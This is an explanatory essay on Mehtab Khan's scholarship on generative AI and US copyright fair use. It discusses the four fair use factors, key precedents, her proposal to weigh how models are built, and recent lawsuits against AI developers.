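# Mehtab Khan on generative AI and copyright law

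## Who Mehtab Khan is and the legal question she writes about

Mehtab Khan is an assistant professor at Cleveland State University College of Law. She writes about copyright, online platforms and the datasets that companies use to build artificial intelligence. Much of her recent work is about generative AI models, which learn patterns from many existing works and produce new text, images or sound on request. Developers have trained many of these models on books, articles, photographs and drawings without asking the copyright owners. Those owners have filed more than 70 infringement lawsuits, according to Harvard Magazine's *Is Copyright Law the Wrong Weapon Against AI?*. Most of the argument is over whether US law excuses the copying as fair use.

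Khan came to that question through her work on internet platforms. Her doctoral dissertation at Berkeley, finished in May 2021, is titled *The Role of Intermediaries in Shaping Fair Use*. According to Cleveland State University College of Law's *Khan, Mehtab*, it grew partly out of the difficulty internet users have in accessing knowledge, and out of the ways Google and Wikipedia handle complex copyright rules to make access easier. Her CV, Khan (2024), lists two earlier fellowships, one in intellectual property at the Wikimedia Foundation in 2015 and another in 2018 at Creative Commons, which writes standard licences for sharing work freely. From 2021 to 2023 she ran a joint Yale and Wikimedia programme on intermediaries at Yale Law School, then spent a year at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, and she has taught at Cleveland State since August 2024. Her writing on AI is less friendly to the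 companies than the broad reading of fair use one might expect from a lawyer with that history. Her 2023 draft on the subject describes generative tools that "infringe on copyrighted works on an unprecedented scale."

### Her texts on AI and copyright

The relevant texts are few, and they differ a good deal in how finished they are.

- September 2022: Khan and Hanna (2022), in *The Subjects and Stages of AI Dataset Development*, mapped the legal issues that come up at each step of building a large dataset. Alex Hanna is a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute. The 79-page paper went up on SSRN, a repository for scholarly drafts, and the *Ohio State Technology Law Journal* took it for its 2023 volume. King (2023), writing from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, where Khan had been a visiting researcher, recommended it to a US agency that was asking about accountability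 for data.
- April 2023: Khan spoke on the first day of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Spring 2023 AI Listening Sessions* (2023), which dealt with literary works and software. Her opening statement fills about three pages of the transcript, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and AI Literary Works Session* (2023).
- 2023: Jiang, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *AI Art and its Impact on Artists*, reviewed the harm that image generators do to working artists and recommended, among other things, a duty to disclose training data, the works from which a model learns. Khan is one of nine authors of this conference paper.
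- 2023: "Fair Use Considerations for Generative AI Platforms", a draft on SSRN by Khan alone, argues that courts should look at decisions made during development when they judge fair use. She presented it at American University in September of that year.
- January 2026: Khan (2026), in *Access to Datasets*, treats access to AI training data as a public good comparable to open libraries. Her university lists *Access to Datasets* (2026) as a conference paper.

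Only the fourth of these addresses fair use directly, and Khan's CV of September 2024 still lists it as a work in progress. Neither her Cleveland State biography nor her more recent one at the Berkman Klein Center mentions a finished version. The Berkman page includes newer articles on AI and access to knowledge and on the governance of cultural property. The first of these is probably the dataset-access project under another name. Her interest seems to have moved in that direction, as Cleveland State also records her as an adviser in 2024 and 2025 to a project on a public-interest corpus for AI. Her fair use argument is therefore best read as her position in 2023, about two years before federal judges first ruled on the training of generative models.

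### What copyright protects, and why training makes copies

Copyright gives the author of an original work exclusive rights over it, chiefly the rights to copy, adapt and distribute it. It protects expression, such as the words of a novel or the composition of a photograph, and to some extent a detailed plot or a fully drawn character. It does not protect facts, ideas, methods or style. A novelist who writes about the siege of Leningrad in clipped, present-tense sentences can stop another writer from copying her paragraphs, but not from writing about the siege in the same style. This matters for disputes over AI because one of the things artists object to most, a machine making pictures in their style, may involve nothing that copyright protects.

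It also gives AI companies their opening argument. In a 2023 Federal Register notice, the Copyright Office described generative AI as "learning" statistical patterns in existing data, and nobody owns a statistical pattern. At the session where Khan spoke, the lawyer Sy Damle gave the example of a language model learning that "Today is a" often comes before "Tuesday" or "beautiful day" and hardly ever before "green". It also learns that the word "rain" nearby makes "Tuesday" the better guess. Damle called these unprotectable facts about language and said that the model stores them, not the works.

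Terry Hart, speaking for the Association of American Publishers, replied that a developer has to copy books before training a model on them. The developer obtains a file of each book, stores it, and breaks the text into tokens, the short fragments that a language model processes. The Copyright Act covers copies that only a machine can read, so Hart argued that this copying infringes unless fair use excuses it. Betsy Rosenblatt, of the Organization for Transformative Works, a fan-fiction group, disagreed about many systems, saying that they turn works into mathematics without saving them in recoverable form.

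Rosenblatt's point is about what a finished model contains, while Hart's is strongest for the files on the developer's disks, so to that extent both can be right. Hart's reasoning about the files is hard to dispute, and it explains why the litigation has centred on fair use. Damle's account of the models was too simple, because some of them can reproduce passages of their training data word for word, which would be odd if they held only general facts about English.

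### The four factors

Judges developed fair use in the nineteenth century, and Congress wrote it into the Copyright Act of 1976. Section 107 of the Act directs courts to consider four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education;
2. the nature of the copied work, since courts excuse the copying of factual material more readily than the copying of fiction or art;
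3. the amount that the defendant took, and how substantial that part was in relation to the whole work;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work or on its value.

The defendant has to make the case for fair use, and the judge weighs the factors together without a formula. The law firm Baker Botts (2026) calls this a "famously fact-specific inquiry". A judgment about one company's model may therefore settle little for the next company, because each case has its own evidence on where the books came from and what the model puts out.

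### Transformative use in Google Books and Warhol

For some thirty years, courts have in practice decided the first factor by asking whether a use is transformative, meaning it serves a different purpose from the original or has a different character. The term comes from a 1990 article by Pierre Leval, then a federal trial judge in New York. The law professor Matthew Sag summarises Leval's question as whether the later use adds value through new insights, understandings or aesthetic purposes, or merely substitutes for the original. The Supreme Court adopted the idea in 1994, in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, a case about a rap parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman".

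Leval, by then an appeals judge, applied it to mass digitisation in *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the Google Books case. Google had scanned more than 20 million library books, most of them without permission, so that users could find where a word appeared. For a book still in copyright, a search showed at most three "snippets" of a few lines each, and Google kept parts of every such book permanently out of view. The appeals court ruled that this was fair use. It reasoned that searching tells people something *about* books, which is a different purpose from reading them, and that a search engine of that kind needs the complete text. Google's profit motive did not change the result. The court put weight on the fact that even a determined user could extract at most about 16 percent of a book, in scattered fragments and after much work.

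AI companies rely heavily on this case, which excused a commercial firm's copying of millions of whole books because of what the firm did with them afterwards. Charlesworth (2025), in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use*, lists it first among the technology precedents that the companies and their supporters invoke, but rejects the conclusion they draw from it. Google's database sent readers towards the books, whereas a generative model can write something for them to read instead. Judges and scholars disagree about whether that difference belongs under purpose or market harm.

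The Supreme Court narrowed transformative use in May 2023, in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*. Lynn Goldsmith had photographed the musician Prince in 1981. *Vanity Fair* paid $400 to let an artist use the photograph as a reference for one illustration, but the artist, Andy Warhol, made a series of portraits from it. When Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed another portrait from the series to the magazine's parent company for $10,000, and Goldsmith received nothing. The foundation argued that Warhol had given the image a new meaning. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that this was not enough. It looked at the particular use in dispute, a licence to a magazine, and found that the photograph and the portrait served substantially the same purpose in that use, illustrating a story about Prince. When the purposes are that close and the use is commercial, the copier needs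 some further justification. The ruling addressed only the first fair use factor.

Both sides of the AI dispute can use *Warhol*. Authors can argue that a company that copies novels to sell a machine that writes fiction is in the same business as the novelist. Edward Lee, a law professor who has followed the AI lawsuits closely, takes the opposite view in *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* (2025). He treats building a model as a "further purpose" with a "different character", the test *Warhol* restated, and applies this to for-profit companies as well as university researchers. *Warhol* at least pushes courts to ask what each act of copying was for. That question was new when Khan worked on her draft. She had given her statement to the Copyright Office a month before the decision, and she presented the draft four months after it.

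### One novel in a training set

Suppose a developer obtains a recent novel, stores it with a million other books, trains a chatbot on them and sells the chatbot by subscription, and the novelist then sues.

On the purpose and character of the use, the developer will say that it wanted patterns of language and that nobody read the novel on its servers. The novelist will say that the patterns are valuable because they let the machine write prose that people enjoy, which is also the purpose of a novel, and that the developer charges for the result. *Google Books* supports the developer and *Warhol* supports the novelist, but neither case settles the point. The nature of the work favours the novelist because fiction is highly creative. IPWatchdog's *‘Artificially Intelligent’ Economics of Fair Use* (2025) calls this factor important, but the factor has seldom decided a case, and the *Google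 Books* court gave it almost no weight. As to amount, the developer copied every word, which would normally count against it. But *Google Books* allows complete copying where the purpose requires it and the public sees little of the text, so much depends on whether the chatbot can recite chapters.

Market harm is the hardest part, and the novelist can point to several kinds of loss. If the developer took the book from a pirate site, she lost at least the sale of a copy. She may also have lost a licence fee. At the Copyright Office session, Catherine Zaller Rowland of the Copyright Clearance Center said that licences for machine learning already existed and that the market was operating. The developer can reasonably reply that no fee was due if the use was fair, so the missing fee alone cannot show that the use was unfair. The novelist can also argue market dilution, the theory that a model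 hurts authors by flooding the market with competing books, even if it never repeats a sentence of theirs.

Dilution would be difficult to prove with the methods economists normally use. IPWatchdog points out that people generate much of this material on demand and may use it privately, where no one can observe it. The models are also available worldwide at once, which leaves no unaffected region for comparison, and the companies may keep the relevant data to themselves. Our novelist might be right that she is losing readers to chatbots and still be unable to estimate how many.

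### Input claims and output claims

The novelist's lawsuit so far is an input claim, which challenges the developer's copying of her book to train the model. An output claim challenges what the model produces. If a subscriber asks for the opening of the novel and the chatbot prints it, or asks for a sequel and gets one with the same characters and recognisable scenes, the novelist can sue over that text, but she has to show that it is substantially similar to protected parts of her book. Similarity to her style alone is not enough. The two kinds of claim can come out differently for the same model, since a company might have a good defence for training but none for a chatbot that reproduces chapters. Outputs can still matter to an input claim. Authors support input claims by arguing that outputs dilute the market, and a model that reproduces its sources also weakens the company's defence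 of training.

Rosenblatt told the Copyright Office that people had to separate three questions: when gathering works for training infringes copyright, who is liable for an output that is too similar to an existing work, and who, if anyone, owns what a model makes. Khan's work concerns the first two. In her statement that afternoon, she said that copyright holders worried about outputs but did not seem to know whether to complain to the platform that hosts the tool, the developers who created it, or whoever collected the works for the dataset.

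## Khan's proposal to judge fair use by how a model was built

Khan's argument about fair use began as an argument about automated tools in general. In an article on online speech, she objects that lawmakers review the errors of content moderation software case by case and rarely examine how companies develop the software. She similarly objects that copyright disputes tend to start when a finished tool produces something that looks like somebody's work, after many people have made decisions that led to it. She developed this point in three texts between September 2022 and September 2023.

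### The dataset paper

Building a large dataset takes dozens of decisions about what to collect, how to label it, what to train on and how to share the result. Khan and Hanna argue that earlier writing covered these decisions only in general discussions of bias and discrimination. They treat collecting data, using it to build and evaluate models, and distributing it to others as separate stages. They then use a matrix of these stages and the people each may harm to identify basic legal issues.

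The paper's keywords include copyright and privacy, but the abstract does not single out any copyright doctrine or take a position on fair use. The framework still suits copyright. For example, when a company scrapes a portrait from a public website, the woman in the picture may have a privacy complaint and the photographer a copyright complaint, and they may want different things from the company. If the company then shares its dataset, both also have to worry about the people who receive it.

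*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) also draws on the paper in a privacy audit of DataComp CommonPool, a large dataset scraped from the web. The audit suggests that regulating such a widely used dataset may be more effective than dealing with each model separately. That is only partly true of copyright, because deleting a picture from a dataset protects its owner against future models but not against those already trained.

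### What Khan asked of the Copyright Office

In her April 2023 statement, Khan asked the U.S. Copyright Office to consider every step in the creation of an AI tool, including copyright issues beyond unauthorized copying and fair use. Mapping the steps would show copyright holders whom to complain to. It would also avoid putting too much responsibility on users and "downstream providers", who "lack the capacity to access and understand the core components of the technology." She said there was more power and information at the input stages.

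The point about information is persuasive because a subscriber to an image generator cannot check what is in the training data. The point about power is weaker, because someone who asks for a picture of a famous cartoon character knows what they are asking for. It is unclear whom Khan meant by downstream providers. A small firm that builds an app on another company's model fits the description, but OpenAI both trains its models and offers them to the public. Another unfinished draft in her CV proposes a legal safe harbour for platforms that host AI output. It builds on Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for their users' posts but does not cover copyright claims. Still, the draft suggests that she does not want hosts to be liable for everything their tools produce.

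Khan also warned against applying one rule to all creative sectors. She said that authors and small-scale artists may have different concerns, and that programmers, fan-fiction writers and Wikipedia editors share their work on different terms. At the same session, Betsy Rosenblatt said that fans cared mostly about plagiarism and credit, not payment. Cynthia Arato, speaking for the News Media Alliance, wanted both compensation and credit for publishers. Fair use can account for differences between markets, but it is a poor way to secure credit for fan writers because US copyright law gives most authors no general right to attribution.

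Her last comment was that the discussion should cover AI development in general and not only generative tools. The fair use draft is narrower.

### The fair use draft

The abstract of "Fair Use Considerations for Generative AI Platforms" outlines Khan's argument. She says that it is unclear how far platforms are liable and that nobody can predict how much of a tool's output will infringe, which makes it hard to say where fair use applies. She concludes that the fair use analysis "should be modified for generative AI cases" and that courts should consider decisions made during development "to identify what is infringing conduct and who should be responsible."

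Khan's proposal extends fair use to questions it doesn't normally decide. Fair use is a defence, so it normally matters only after the copyright owner has a case for infringement. Other rules decide whether an output is too similar to an existing work, and whether a company is liable for copying by its customers (secondary liability). Khan may have good reason to connect these questions, since a single decision, such as leaving hundreds of duplicates of a picture in a dataset, can affect all of them. But a judge who put them all under fair use would risk deciding who is to blame before deciding whether anyone infringed.

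The abstract also doesn't specify whether the new evidence would inform the four existing factors or become a fifth. A court could add a fifth without waiting for Congress, because the statute says the factors "shall include" the four it lists.

### One illustration, from website to imitation

Suppose an illustrator posts a painting of a fox in a yellow raincoat on her website. The painting ends up in an image generator's training data, and the generator later produces a very similar image for a subscriber.

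| Step | Who acts | The copy | The legal question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping | A group that runs a web crawler | The image file from her site | Is it fair use to copy the file for a collection? |
| Dataset | A university lab that selects and captions pictures | The file again, unless the dataset holds only links | Does fair use cover compiling and sharing it for research? |
| Training | A company that builds the generator | Working copies, and perhaps a memorised version in the model | Is training fair use, and does the model contain a copy? |
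| Platform | A company that sells access | The model on its servers | Must it answer for what customers make? |
| Request | A subscriber who types a prompt | The new picture, if it is close enough to hers | Does it take her expression or only her style, and who made it? |

At the scraping step, Khan's approach would lead a court to ask whether the illustrator had refused. A website can use a robots.txt file to turn away some crawlers and admit others, but compliance is voluntary. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How do data owners say no?*, studied such signals in scraped image-and-text datasets and noted that disregard of owners' wishes has begun to come up in copyright lawsuits. Khan's approach would require a change in the law, which now gives a refusal little weight. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court remarked that a fair use needs no permission, so a refusal does not count against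 the person who copies.

The dataset step is now the subject of its own lawsuit, *Evox Productions v. Stanford University*. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Was ImageNet Offered Illegally?* (2026), Stanford researchers scraped nearly 14 million images for the ImageNet dataset and intended it only for academic research. Stanford pleads fair use, and the statute mentions research and scholarship, but a company that trained a commercial generator on the same images could not automatically claim that purpose. Such restrictions are common, with 23 percent of supervised training datasets under research or non-commercial licences, according to the Oxford Law Blogs (2025). Khan's approach would consider how the dataset passed from the lab to the company, including whether anyone at the company read the terms.

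Khan's proposal could also help a careful developer. Suppose a stranger had reposted the fox under a licence that let anyone use it. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025) explain in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* that such a licence is worthless and that relying on it in good faith is no defence. The company would have to argue fair use, and a court that considered how the model was built could count the company's check of the licence in its favour.

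On training, the law professor Rebecca Tushnet told Harvard Magazine that current law will probably treat a model as containing a copy of a work if a user can easily prompt it to produce a decent one. She expects this to apply to only a handful of widely available works. An obscure picture of a fox is unlikely to be among them, unless the dataset contains many copies of it. Under Khan's approach, it would also matter whether the company looked for duplicates.

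The platform step concerns the safeguards the seller put in place. A company that runs a generator on its own servers can screen prompts and block outputs. A developer that releases the model for anyone to download loses that control.

The analysis of the final step depends on the prompt. If the subscriber types the illustrator's name and gets a new animal, the picture may copy only her style, and Khan's proposal would not make that an infringement. If the subscriber instead asks for "a fox dressed for rain" and gets the illustrator's fox almost line for line, the subscriber may be liable without ever having heard of her, because ignorance is no defence to infringement, though it can reduce the damages. Khan's case for looking at how the model was built is strongest here, because only the people who built and ran the system could have prevented the copy.

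### Whose purpose counts

Sy Damle, who represented the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz at the U.S. Copyright Office session, gave the industry's answer to this kind of inquiry. He said courts judge an intermediate copy by its ultimate purpose, not in isolation. His precedents were *Google Books* and two older software cases, *Sega v. Accolade* and *Sony v. Connectix*, in which companies had copied whole programs to make compatible games or a compatible game system. On this view, developers copy works only to extract facts that nobody owns, and the outputs almost never resemble the originals. Damle cited a research team that tried to make an image generator reproduce 350,000 of its training pictures and succeeded 0.03 percent of the time.

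That comes to about 105 pictures, a tiny share, which is good evidence that image generators do not work by storing everything. It is less helpful to an illustrator who wants to know whether her picture is one of them. The figure was also only for images. Arato told the session that her members did dispute the claim about outputs, and thought AI text could very easily be substantially similar to their own.

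Damle was right about the precedents, but their facts were simpler because in each case one company both did the copying and made the product that justified it. The fox passed from a crawler to a university lab to a company, and each may have had its own purpose. A court looking for the "ultimate purpose" would still have to decide whose purpose to consider. *Warhol*'s focus on the particular use in dispute fits Khan's method better than Damle's.

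Derek Slater, speaking for Creative Commons, separated the stages much as Khan did and thought the division useful for choosing remedies, many of them voluntary, such as opt-outs at the scraping stage. Slater would usually hold the user responsible for an infringing output, since the user writes the prompt, and thought that in most cases the maker of the tool did not contribute to the infringement. That seems right when the user sets out to copy a known character, but it is hard to defend when a subscriber would have accepted any fox.

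### Three scholarly alternatives

Matthew Sag considered training usually fair. At the listening session, Sag called the collection of training data a classic "non-expressive use", meaning that a machine processes the works and nobody reads them for what they express. Courts had already accepted such copying for a plagiarism detector and searchable libraries of scanned books. Sag made an exception for large models that memorise enough of their training data to produce infringing works. To prevent that, Sag wanted the Copyright Office to publish best practices, such as removing duplicates and controlling the size of the model relative to its data.

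These are development decisions too, so Sag and Khan differ less than they first appear to, but Sag cares about them because they affect the model's output. A developer who took every precaution against memorisation would face little risk under Sag's test, even if it had ignored the illustrator's refusal, while the refusal could still count against it under Khan's. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* adopted Sag's term "indirect substitution" when discussing market dilution, but disagreed with Sag's conclusion on market harm.

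Charlesworth thinks all four fair use factors weigh against the companies. She disputes their premise that a model learns only uncopyrightable information about the works, and considers mass copying for commercial generators unfair under the ordinary test. If she is right, a court has little need to know how a company built its model, except to work out who else is liable. Khan's proposal matters most to a judge who accepts neither Sag's starting point nor Charlesworth's, and so has to decide on the facts of each system.

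The work closest to Khan's is by Katherine Lee and A. Feder Cooper, both computer scientists, and James Grimmelmann, a law professor. They describe a generative AI "supply chain" of eight stages. Cooper's doctoral thesis, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), lists these as creating works, converting them into data, assembling datasets, initial training, fine-tuning (further training for a narrower task), deployment, generation and alignment (adjusting the model's behaviour). Decisions at several of these stages can affect whether a generated picture of a beagle looks like Snoopy, and a different organisation may control each stage.

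Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann agree with Khan that how a dataset was assembled can affect whether an output is fair use. Instead of asking for a modified fair use test, they apply existing copyright doctrines, from substantial similarity to secondary liability, one at a time along the generative AI supply chain. This is slower, but it leaves responsibility to be decided under the doctrines that normally govern it. They also decline to say who should be liable. In a later essay, *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), Cooper and Grimmelmann reject any single fair use analysis for all training datasets because the systems differ. Khan also rejected a single solution, but mostly because creative communities have different customs.

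Their work also reveals a problem that Khan's abstract does not address. If courts required developers to respond to complaints about infringing outputs, and did not accept technical difficulty as an excuse, releasing models openly would become very risky. Companies with closed services could add filters and keep operating. A legal test that rewards safeguards may therefore favour large closed platforms, which would be awkward for Khan, who defends open access to knowledge in other work.

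### Do the existing factors already allow this?

The existing fair use factors already let courts consider much of how a model was built. In *Google Books*, the court relied partly on the limits that Google had built into its snippets. Filters on a chatbot could count in the same way, both for the amount of the work that reaches the public and for market harm. The use of pirated copies is also relevant to market harm.

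Whether the developer's knowledge matters is more contested. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann suggest that a court might be more lenient towards a company that trained on Books3, a collection of pirated books, if the company didn't know where the books came from. They cite *Harper & Row v. Nation* (1985), in which the Supreme Court counted a magazine's knowing exploitation of a stolen manuscript against it. But in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) the Court doubted that bad faith has any role in fair use.

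Evidence about development can also help the companies. In *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, Edward Lee traces the practice of training on huge, varied datasets to university researchers, who found that more data made their models better. Lee says this history supports fair use under the first factor. A court that followed Khan's advice and studied how developers came to build these models might agree with Lee.

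Khan therefore seems to call for more change to the test than she needs, since judges can already consider most of what she wants them to. Her proposal would make two real changes. It would give weight to an owner's refusal, and it would use fair use to divide responsibility among several companies. The second seems to me better suited to the rules on secondary liability.

### Getting the evidence

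Once a lawsuit begins, the copyright owner can demand internal documents from the developer and subpoena others, such as the lab that compiled the dataset. *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which the judge ruled separately on pirated books and on training, shows that a court can learn how a company acquired its material. But before an illustrator can sue, she needs some reason to believe that her picture was used. Developers often release a model without information about its training data, even when they describe the model as open source. Some records may not exist. Khan herself describes some scraped open datasets as "untraceable" in an abstract for the Law & Technology Workshop (2026).

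In *Reasonable Intelligence*, Anderson (2025) offers a partial answer, which is to examine what developers do to reduce infringement, such as filtering, cutting off repeat infringers and testing their own models for failures. A developer's reluctance to let outsiders study its model could also count as unreasonable. Fair use law already gives companies some reason to keep good records, because the defendant has to prove the defence. But that pressure begins only after the illustrator has shown that somebody copied her fox.

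## The lawsuits against image and text generators

In the fair use draft, Khan complains that it is unclear how far platforms are liable and how much of a generator's output infringes. Courts have since begun to address both questions. Bruni (2026) counts nearly one hundred active US copyright suits over generative AI, though most of the rulings on training come from a few of them. Before those rulings, Khan had helped describe the harm that led artists to sue.

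### What the artists reported

Jiang and colleagues, including Khan, published *AI Art and its Impact on Artists* in August 2023. The version of the abstract in Khan's CV lists reputational damage, unfair competition and plagiarism, and says that many students are quitting the field. The published version replaces unfair competition with economic loss, adds copyright infringement and omits the claim about students. The change was sensible because the evidence for these harms is uneven.

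The evidence for reputational damage and plagiarism consists of individual cases. The cartoonist Sarah Andersen described one in a *New York Times* essay in December 2022. Far-right trolls had spent years rewriting her comics to carry their own messages, and she saw that an image generator would let them do it in her drawing style with much less effort. Days after the Korean illustrator Kim Jung Gi died in October 2022, a developer released a model trained on his drawings. Such cases show that the harm occurs, but not how common it is. They also largely concern style, which copyright does not protect.

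Evidence of lost income was also thin in 2023. At the U.S. Copyright Office session where Khan spoke, Mary Rasenberger of the Authors Guild mentioned a writer who had already lost 75 percent of her income to AI. The writer was one of about 1,700 in the Guild's survey, and Rasenberger gave no average loss.

The claim about students is the weakest. The best figures come from *Glaze* (2023), a paper on a tool that protects artists from generators that imitate their style. The paper surveyed 1,207 people, nearly all of them working artists, and 88 percent of the artists expected AI mimicry to discourage new students. Their answer is a forecast by people with reason to worry, and the survey did not count anyone who left.

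Copyright lawsuits can remedy only some of this harm. An artist who loses commissions to an image generator has a copyright claim only if someone copied protected work in the process. The paper mainly recommends disclosure of training data and tools that keep art out of that data, neither of which depends on winning a fair use case.

### Image generators: is there a copy in the model?

Andersen, the lead plaintiff, and two other artists, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, filed *Andersen v. Stability AI* in San Francisco in January 2023. They sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, along with Midjourney and DeviantArt, an art-sharing site that offered a generator based on Stable Diffusion. They later added Runway, which had helped develop the model.

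Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the complaint in October 2023. McKernan and Ortiz lost their copyright claims because they had not registered their works, which US law requires before most copyright lawsuits but many working artists don't do. In August 2024 Orrick let a rewritten complaint go ahead against all four companies. In it, the artists challenged the finished model as well as the training, alleging that Stable Diffusion contains their pictures in compressed form. They quoted a claim by Stability's former chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. A judge has to assume at that stage that such allegations are true, so Orrick did not decide whether they were. He also left fair use for later.

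The theory matters for Khan's first uncertainty. If the model contains copies, a company that merely runs or distributes it may infringe, even if it had no part in the training. DeviantArt is in that position, and would face much less risk if the model contained no copies. Liability may therefore depend more on a technical finding about the model than on who made which decision during development. The German non-profit LAION, which compiled the dataset, is not a defendant, although Khan's approach would have a court examine its decisions too.

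In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, an English court ruled on whether Stable Diffusion contains copies of the images it was trained on. Getty, a photo agency, accused Stability of copying millions of its photographs. During the trial in June 2025, Getty dropped its claim over training because it could not show that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim over outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. On the remaining copyright claim, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held in November 2025 that the model was not an "infringing copy" because it does not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark point about images that carried its watermark, and in December the judge let it appeal on the copyright question. Getty's American case, which it moved from Delaware to California in August 2025, does not face the same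 obstacle over where the training took place.

A week after the English ruling, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics. The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the German court had lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce on request, while Getty had no comparable proof for its photographs as a whole. Both results suggest that whether a model contains copies has to be decided for particular works, which fits Khan's complaint that nobody can say in general how much infringes.

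### Pirated books and the purpose of each copy

The first two fair use rulings on generative models came from San Francisco. Crowell & Moring's *AI Companies Prevail in Path Breaking Decisions on Fair Use* (2025) dates them to June 23 and 25, 2025.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic over its chatbot, Claude. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites, and had also bought printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Judge William Alsup held that training and scanning the purchased books were both fair use. He held that building a permanent library from the pirated files was not, partly because Anthropic meant to keep books that it might never use for training. The claim over the pirated downloads therefore went forward, according to NISO's *Judgments AI and Fair Use Favor Anthropic and Meta Now* (2025).

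Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025. It was the largest copyright settlement in US history, and it resulted from where the company got its books, since Alsup had excused the training itself. The settlement covers only past conduct and leaves claims over outputs open. It also kept an appeals court from reviewing Alsup's reasoning on training.

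Alsup's method resembles the stage-by-stage inquiry in Khan's draft, which predates his ruling and so does not compare the two. Khan's CV lists a March 2024 talk on lessons from the AI copyright lawsuits, also well before the ruling. Alsup asked what each set of copies was for, but he did so under the existing four factors and did not need a modified test. He also did not have to divide responsibility among several companies, because Anthropic had downloaded the books, trained the model and sold the service itself.

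Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that separation two days later in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its Llama models, according to the law firm Fross Zelnick. Chhabria thought a court had to judge the downloading by its ultimate purpose, which was training. He granted Meta summary judgment (a decision without a trial) on that claim, but did not yet rule on a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them.

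The disagreement continues. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, tells the court in the OpenAI litigation that getting material from "unsavory sources" is a matter for the fourth factor and "not a distinct use". The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues in its brief that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use. Alsup's view seems to me stronger where a company keeps books it does not train on, since training cannot explain those copies. Chhabria's view is more natural for a file that a company downloads, uses once and deletes.

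### Market dilution

Chhabria's ruling is better known for its discussion of market harm. Like Alsup, he called the training highly transformative, but he thought market harm mattered more. He wrote that companies were creating something that "often will dramatically undermine the market for those works", as quoted in Willkie's *Fair Use or Foul Play* (2025). Meta won because the authors offered speculation rather than evidence that Llama would dilute the market for their books. Chhabria added that the decision did not mean Meta's training was lawful.

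Edward Hasbrouck of the National Writers Union had made the argument earlier, at the 2023 Copyright Office session, where he said that AI replaced writers through "one-for-many" substitution, and that this was still substitution. The Copyright Office also supported the theory in a May 2025 report. Alsup did not accept it, and compared the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing works. The comparison is weak because it leaves out the speed and cost that the authors were complaining about.

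One better objection, from Sag, is that individual copyrights are a poor fit for a speculative collective harm. If a million AI romances depress the sales of every romance novelist, it is hard to say how much of the loss came from copying any one novelist's book. Models trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books might flood the market too. Noble and McSherry (2026), in *EFF to Courts*, compare the present alarm to the fear that cameras would replace portrait painters, and note that portraiture revived instead. But camera makers, unlike AI developers, did not have to copy artists' work to build their product.

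An older case supports the dilution argument less than it might appear to. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected a fair use defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross, a start-up, had used material from the legal database Westlaw to train its own legal search tool. Mondaq's *Two Key Federal Court Rulings on AI Training and Copyright* stresses that Ross competed directly with Westlaw. This is ordinary competition between one product and another, and Ross's tool did not generate text.

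Dilution is the idea in these rulings closest to the "unfair competition" in the abstract on Khan's CV, although the paper came first and did not present unfair competition as a fair use theory. The parallel extends to the students, since Chhabria thought that AI books would hardly affect sales of Agatha Christie but might keep the next Agatha Christie from finding enough readers to go on writing. Proving that would require sales or earnings data for new authors from before and after the models arrived, not just a survey of what artists expect, such as the one in *Glaze*.

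### The OpenAI cases

The next important ruling should come from New York. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the litigation to lawsuits that the Authors Guild and *The New York Times* filed in late 2023. A dozen similar cases came together before Judge Sidney Stein in April 2025. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial, and on November 6 he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. He had not ruled by mid-November.

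The stakes are larger than in the California cases. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The US government has sided with OpenAI on training. The Wikimedia Foundation, where Khan once held a fellowship, supports neither party. According to Rijo, Wikimedia argues in its brief that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not.

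That distinction usefully adds to the stages that Khan and Hanna mapped in 2022. A chatbot that fetches an article does so long after training, each time somebody asks about the news. It can take readers from a newspaper the same day, and that loss is far easier to prove than dilution.

The New York litigation also raises Khan's question about liability more directly than *Bartz* or *Kadrey* did, because it has two main defendants. OpenAI built the models, while Microsoft invested in the company, supplied computing power and sells its own assistant, Copilot. Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use* reports that Microsoft has separately asked for a ruling that training the model behind Copilot was fair use. Even if Stein agrees with both companies on training, he may still have to decide who is liable for an output that copies an article.

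### How much output infringes

In October 2025 Stein let the authors pursue a claim over outputs, finding that a jury could consider ChatGPT's detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones* too similar to the novel. The ruling matters for counting infringing outputs because nearly all the available measurements detect only word-for-word or near-identical copies, and would miss a summary that takes a novel's plot and characters.

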